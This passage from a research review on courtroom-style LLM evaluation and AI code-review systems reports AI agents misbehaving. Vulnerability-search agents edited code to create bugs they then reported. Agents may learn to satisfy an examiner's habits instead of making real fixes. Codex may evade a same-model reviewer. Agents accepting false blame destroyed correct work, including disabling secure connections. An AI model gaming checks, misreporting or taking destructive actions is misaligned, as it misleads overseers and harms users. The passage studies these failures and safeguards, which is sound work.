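The comparison of CourtEval with the system that has a critic but no defender comes closest to measuring the effect of a defence. CourtEval's gain is 0.03 on summaries and 0.05 on conversations, though some of it may have other causes, because different teams designed the two systems. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, people had rated a summary 2 out of 5. The grader proposed 3, the critic called for 1, and the defender said that was too harsh and suggested 2, which the grader accepted. In another, the defender wrongly supported the grader's inflated score and the critic prevailed. A defender can pull a score back towards the middle of a scale in this way, but it can't do the same for a ruling on whether a package is missing, because the answer is either yes or no.

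In D3, the extra jurors and their personas account for the entire measured gain. Harrasse and colleagues report 72.5% for one juror without a persona, 81.3% for five such jurors and 85.1% for five with personas. The ordinary single judge also scores 72.5%, so the results show no gain from the advocates. A direct test of whether the advocates help would have five jurors vote without reading any advocacy. At 850 tokens per judgment, five separate judges would use about 4,250 tokens, somewhat more than the 3,050 used by the one-round version of D3. The personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks but only 0.5 on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which are more like checking an installation.

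Similarly, CourtGuard's accuracy seems to come more from its policy documents than from the debate about them. On one benchmark, adding a second policy raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while adding a second round of debate lowered it by 0.6. When Suleymanov and colleagues used Llama-70B instead of GPT-OSS-20B, the courtroom had the same average accuracy as a single judge that reasoned before deciding. This fits the earlier finding that a clear written standard can matter more than a stronger judge.

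Using GPT-5-mini, Steging and colleagues compared the courtroom with a single call on 1,250 questions, most of them legal. The two methods gave different answers to less than a tenth of the questions, and the courtroom was right in 47.0% of those cases. Replacing the single call with the courtroom would therefore have lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Argument did help in some cases, mainly where a clause had both a literal and a practical reading. In one, a privacy policy mentioned location data in general, and the question was whether this covered location data from Wi-Fi. The single call answered no because the clause didn't mention Wi-Fi, while the courtroom correctly answered yes.

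#### Swapping sides

In PROClaim, the advocates switch sides and debate again, which tests whether an advocate's case depends on the evidence or only on its assigned side. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed role switching, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or five claims out of 120. The second debate also collected more evidence, and losing that evidence may explain the drop better than losing the switch. Differences this small are hard to interpret because three runs of the complete system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%.

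All three PROClaim judges also leaned towards rejection, calling claims refuted or inconclusive too often even though they heard both sides. The scoring compensates by counting "inconclusive" as "supported", which amounts to a presumption of innocence. SetupX has a similar option that needs no defender, since its judge could dismiss any charge that its commands leave undecided.

### Judges misled by persuasive arguers

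A defender is useful only if the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one, and recent results suggest that models can produce many bad ones. In a case study of role switching, Chowdhury and colleagues found that a model could argue plausibly for opposite conclusions, depending on the side it was given. *CourtReasoner* (2025), a benchmark of complex legal reasoning, found invalid arguments in more than 60% of the outputs of leading models and irrelevant citations in more than 53%. Those models are now old, but the test shows that fluent legal prose can make faulty logic hard to notice.

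Agreement among judges does not protect against wrong verdicts. When Chowdhury and colleagues stopped the PROClaim debaters from searching for new evidence, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but the average kappa between judges rose from 0.47 to 0.60. With less evidence to consider, the judges agreed more often on wrong answers.

Older experiments tested more directly whether a truthful opponent keeps the judge from being misled. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any arguments. Model judges still sided with the debater arguing for the wrong answer in about a quarter of the debates.

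*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

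A SetupX judge hears one side, like a judge in consultancy, but it can enter the container and inspect the disputed evidence. A second arguer should therefore help less than in the story experiment, and should help most with facts that one or two commands are unlikely to uncover.

### When a defence is worth adding

A defence lowers the rate of false failures but raises the rate of false passes, so whether it reduces wrong verdicts overall depends on how much of the work is sound. In VulTrial, the defence prevented false alarms on 26 of every 100 harmless functions but let through 21 more of every 100 vulnerable ones. At those rates, a defence reduces wrong verdicts overall only if more than 44% of the functions are harmless. For the lawyer in the test with artificial innocent defendants, the threshold is 56%. A defence would therefore be more suitable for a tool that usually installs projects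 correctly than for one that usually fails.

SetupX may also have little bias towards guilty verdicts for a defence to correct. Ignoring chance variation, its 92% pass rate means that a perfect defence could prevent at most about eight false failures per 100 sound installations. If only 40% of a weak tool's installations were sound, raising the false-pass rate by more than about five percentage points would outweigh that gain. Both defences above raised it by about 20 points.

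For many charges, such as the missing netCDF4 in the weather example, checking directly works better than hearing a defence. A defender's argument adds nothing to the result of a command and could only distract from it. But the judge may need help when a fact in the agent's favour is somewhere it wouldn't look, such as a note in the documentation that a feature works only on Windows. It may also need help when a requirement has two reasonable readings, as with the privacy policy.

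A limited defence could supply such facts without the rhetoric. The defender would enter only after the judge had provisionally upheld a charge, and it could submit only a line from a project file or a command to run. The judge would check the line or run the command itself, and would ignore any argument. This resembles the evidence rule that made Qiu and Gill's critic helpful rather than harmful. The defence would add one model call for each charge the judge provisionally upholds.

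The defender would still have an advantage, because nobody could reply to it. It might submit a true but misleading fact, for example that a package is listed as optional, even though a documented command needs it. The prosecutor would need one reply, under the same evidence rule, to point to that command.

To test whether adding a defender is worthwhile, an experimenter could give the same charges to three judges. The first would work as in SetupX, the second would receive the defender's evidence, and the third would have no defender but could run as many extra commands as the defence had used. If the third judge did as well as the second, SetupX would need a higher command limit rather than a defender.

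## Deployed review systems and the effects of feeding charges back

Several companies already use one model to look for problems in code and another to filter what it finds. These systems handle far more work than any of the experiments, but the companies mostly publish figures on the findings that reached a person. They rarely report what the filter wrongly removed or what the first model missed.

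### Code review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in a proposed code change and then verify them to remove false alarms. According to Anthropic's documentation, the verification step checks each suspected bug against how the code actually behaves. The company uses the system on nearly every change to its own code. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

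OpenAI's reviewer is a single trained model with access to the whole codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which looks much better, because ignored comments lower OpenAI's score but count in the reviewer's favor in Anthropic's. If engineers acted on 53 of 100 comments, marked one as incorrect and ignored the other 46, 1% of the comments would be wrong by Anthropic's measure and 53% would be useful by OpenAI's.

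Neither measure gives the ground truth. An engineer may ignore a correct comment about a minor fault, or make an unnecessary change because it is quicker than arguing. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) calculates precision from the share of suggestions that developers adopt, as judged by an LLM, so a mistake by the LLM would change the reported precision.

OpenAI tuned its reviewer to make fewer but more reliable comments. By its reasoning, a comment is worth making if

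pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. This is the same as p > (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is then worth making if p is above 21%, but one about a fault that would waste six minutes needs a p of 94%. SetupX doesn't weigh charges in this way, since any upheld charge fails the installation.

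Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a model in a role close to the judge's. In its system, described in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), up to seven specialised reviewers examine a change, and a coordinator on a more capable model merges duplicate findings and drops speculative or false ones. The coordinator reads the source code when it is unsure. In 30 days, the system reviewed 48,095 changes and produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review.

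Engineers overrode Cloudflare's system on only 0.6% of changes. However, the system blocks a change only for serious problems and still approves one with a single warning, so there was usually nothing to override. Cloudflare does not report how many findings the coordinator dropped, or how many of those were real.

### The search for security flaws

Cloudflare's search for security flaws is closer to the prosecutor and judge protocol. A model asked to find bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not", according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), so the company has a second agent try to disprove each finding. Like the SetupX judge, that agent can't add findings of its own.

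Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which the searching agent must state who the attacker is and supply a test that demonstrates the flaw in the original code. Cloudflare requires the original code because agents sometimes edited the code to make an attack work, then reported the bug they had created. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 passed validation. A separate system running on a different model then removes duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production.

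Cloudflare does not claim to know how many bugs its system misses, because nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase. Repeated runs continue to find new ones. The system also reruns any search that finds nothing, because a crashed search can look like a clean result.

There is better outside evidence for Anthropic's vulnerability search. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model reported 23,019 flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

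flyingpenguin (2026), a critic of the project, points out that the 90.6% figure applies only to the findings that people checked. Anthropic multiplies all 6,202 by the 62.4% rate to predict nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable only if the checked findings were typical of the rest.

A reviewer's measured precision can depend more on what counts as a "real" finding than on its mistakes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 45 reports from a security scanner. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The scanner's precision was 91% if any bug counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities count.

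### Falconer's documentation court

Falconer sells software that keeps a company's internal documents up to date. When a developer changes the code, the software has to decide which documents have become wrong. Falconer first asked a model to rate factors such as relevance on numerical scales, but found the ratings inconsistent. Its *LLM-as-a-Courtroom* describes the system that replaced them.

A prosecutor argues that a document needs updating. Each piece of its evidence must quote the code change and the document exactly and identify a specific harm. For example, the document might say that all requests run in the background, but the new code makes the user wait. A defence agent disputes the evidence and the harm. Five jurors then vote separately, and at least three must vote guilty for the case to reach the judge. The judge, a stronger model, makes the final decision and writes the edits.

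After three months of use, Falconer reported how much each stage filtered out. Applied to 10,000 code changes, its percentages give the following numbers:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Code changes | 10,000 |
| After the first filter removes 65% | 3,500 |
| After further screening removes 95% of those | 175 |
| After the court dismisses 63% of its cases | 65 |
| Correct, if Falconer is right 83% of the time | 54 |

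Falconer says its system is right 83% of the time when it refers a case to people, but does not explain who judged this or how. The figure also measures only precision, not missed updates. If 1% of the other 9,935 changes had made a document wrong, the system would have missed 99 necessary updates, more than the 54 it found. Falconer accepts some misses because it thinks false alarms damage users' trust faster.

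A reader on the discussion site Hacker News asked whether the procedure was worth the cost of running four roles. The developers replied that only 1% to 2% of changes reach the full court, and that a single agent's judgment is valuable for the earlier screening. According to another reply, the roles see different context, so each can add independent reasoning.

These replies address the cost and the rationale but don't show that the court improves decisions. To show that, Falconer would need to report how a single judge does on the same cases. Given its figures, the court could be very useful or useless. If all 110 dismissed cases were groundless, the court raised precision from 31% to 83%. But if 83% of the dismissed cases were also real, it left precision unchanged and discarded about 91 necessary updates.

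Falconer also reports that its jurors sometimes agree even though it set them up to vary. It is still investigating whether they agree because the evidence is strong or because they share a bias.

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes Salesforce's "Conclave" code review, in which reviewers challenge one another's findings, an advocate defends the code, and a judge rules on the remaining issues. The judge can downgrade a pass but can't pass work that has failed a check. This protects against false passes, whereas the SetupX judge protects against false failures because it can only uphold or dismiss charges. Salesforce describes only two pieces of work and gives no error rates. The review required no changes in the main example, so that example doesn't show how well the process handles defective code.

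All of these companies have a commercial interest in AI tools or services and chose which results to publish. The outside checks of Anthropic's findings are therefore stronger evidence than the acceptance rates or Falconer's 83%.

### How SetupX turns charges into lessons

In SetupX, the prosecutor's charges can affect later installations as well as the current verdict, because a model uses them to write lessons for the experience store. Its prompt describes the charges as "the cleanest causal knowledge source" and instructs it to use them first. Each lesson contains advice, a set of commands and a list of the errors it applies to. One lesson advises the agent to resolve version conflicts within Poetry, a package manager, instead of installing packages by hand.

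The model has to trace each problem to the action that fixed it. However, the prosecutor files its charges after the setup agent has stopped, so the trajectory contains no fix for a defect that only the prosecutor found. The model has to work out that fix itself, which is easy for a missing package but harder for a version conflict, and nobody tests the fix before it enters the store.

The published part of the prompt also contains no instruction to ignore charges the judge dismissed. If the model learned from the dismissed matplotlib charge in the weather example, it might advise agents to install every optional package, which would waste time and could create new conflicts.

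Zhou and colleagues' system can demote bad lessons. When the agent next asks for advice, a model examines up to five steps that followed the previous advice and records whether that advice helped. Lessons with a good record then rank higher. The example record for the Poetry lesson shows 37 successes in 63 hits, which multiplies its similarity score by about 2.4, compared with 1 for an unused lesson. This check can detect advice that fails to remove an error, but not advice that removes the error and leaves the installation defective.

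### Better installations or a better fit to the examiner

An agent can learn a real fix from a charge. If the prosecutor finds that `weather fetch` crashes because netCDF4 is missing, a good lesson would be to install every required package and try a documented command before stopping, which would help any user.

The agent might also learn something that only helps it pass. The prosecutor tries a subset of the commands in the README. If it usually chose the first two, the agent could learn from the charges to get those working and neglect the rest. The pass rate would rise, as it would if the agent had learned to do better work overall.

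Removing the test projects' lessons from the store kept the agent from remembering their solutions. But the same kind of examiner supplied charges to the store and measured the store's ten-point effect, so testing on new projects doesn't show whether the agent has adapted to that examiner's habits.

A held-out examiner could test whether the stored lessons teach real fixes or only help satisfy the usual examiner. It might be a different model with different instructions, or a set of hidden tests like those in DeployBench. Its findings must never enter the store. Both examiners would grade the same containers, some installed with the store and some without. If the store adds ten points under both, the lessons probably teach real fixes. If it adds ten under the usual examiner but only two under the held-out one, most of the gain probably comes from fitting the usual examiner.

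The two examiners must also be about equally accurate, since a less accurate one would measure a smaller gain even when the fixes are real. The evaluator should test both on installations whose condition is known. The human ratings of connected projects are the closest thing to a held-out examiner, but they compare SetupX with Qwen Code, not SetupX with and without the store.

The same question arises when a company trains a model with a reviewer. The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, for instance, learned to earn higher grades from the model that checked it. OpenAI treats its deployed reviewer separately from the checks it uses in training. Trębacz and colleagues explain that training checks can tolerate more false alarms, and that a model trained too hard to pass them may write overcautious or stylised code.

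OpenAI watches for signs that its coding model, Codex, is learning to evade a reviewer built on the same underlying model. Code authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and on 53% of those on human code. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in tests on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human code than of those in Codex's code. Blind spots shared by Codex and the reviewer could explain this, although the bugs in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

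Cloudflare feeds validation failures back to the agents that search for flaws. The initial rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which the company attributes to better background information for those agents. The agents may also have learned what the validator accepts. Cloudflare tests changes to its prompts on a held-out codebase, but it measures how much of the code the search covers, which doesn't show whether the agents learned this.

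### Agents that accept false blame

Feedback can also cause an agent to damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in six domains. The agent either completed some work correctly or took over correct work from an earlier session. A message, a document or sometimes the agent's own misleading notes then suggested that this work had caused a problem.

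In one scenario, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault and asked the agent to fix it. The agent could find the approval for the setting, but not the external record that would prove the accusation false. The right response was to leave the setting alone and ask for more evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed, but still removed the setting and disabled secure connections to the site.

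After the agent finished, the researchers measured harm by replaying fixed events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website. A model judged whether the agent had accepted the blame, and its judgments matched expert labels in 85% of the audited runs.

Across 14 models in the Claude Code harness, agents at least partly accepted the blame in 3.5% to 68.7% of runs and damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate on both measures. Claude Opus 5 accepted the blame in 8.7% of runs but damaged the work in 19.7%, so agents could also cause damage without accepting the blame. In more than half of the runs where it damaged the work, it had first cited the evidence that supported that work.

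Grok 4.5's rate of damaging work also varied with the harness, from 27.3% of runs in Claude Code to 43.1% in OpenCode. Accusations were especially effective when they came from someone in authority or were part of the project's standing instructions.

Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards with two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, in four harnesses:

| Safeguard | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work |
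|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Instruction to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Software blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| The same block, but only when the transcript shows signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The instruction prevented the most false confessions, while blocking the action prevented slightly more damage. But every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have had a perfect record. The results don't show how often these safeguards would prevent a necessary repair.

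The damage rates may also overstate the damage from ordinary SetupX charges, because an agent can check most of those in the container. They are more relevant when the deciding fact is outside the container, as when a download test fails and the cause could be either the weather server or a wrong address. An agent might also accept a charge just because it came with a guilty verdict, and a false lesson in the experience store would reach later agents as part of their normal instructions.

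### When a false failure leads to a repair

When a reviewer wrongly fails a working installation and the verdict triggers a repair, the repair can break the installation. If the verdict only lowers a benchmark score, the installation still works, and an evaluator who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct the score.

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 installations are sound, and the review rejects 11.4 sound and 14.4 defective ones. If a repair agent received all the rejected installations, fixed half of the defective ones, and damaged sound ones at the rates Mao and colleagues found, from 12.5% to 60%, it would fix 7.2 installations and break between 1.4 and 6.9. The repairs would help even in the worst case, though only slightly.

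With a better setup tool, they may do more harm than good. If 95 of 100 installations are sound, the same reviewer would reject 13.6 sound and 3.6 defective ones. The repair agent would fix 1.8 of the defective installations and break between 1.7 and 8.1 of the sound ones. A reviewer accurate enough to help a weak tool may therefore be too unreliable to direct repairs for a strong one.

Even a true charge can lead to a harmful repair. Cloudflare found that some patches written by a model fixed the original bug but broke other code. Its current system requires the test for the bug to fail before the patch and pass afterwards, and blocks the patch if new failures appear elsewhere. A person must still approve the patch.

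SetupX could apply the same rule to a copy of the container. The repair agent would reproduce the failure, make the change, then rerun the failing command and everything that worked before. If the failure disappeared and nothing else broke, the repaired copy would replace the original. If the agent couldn't reproduce the failure, it would leave the installation unchanged and report what evidence it needed.
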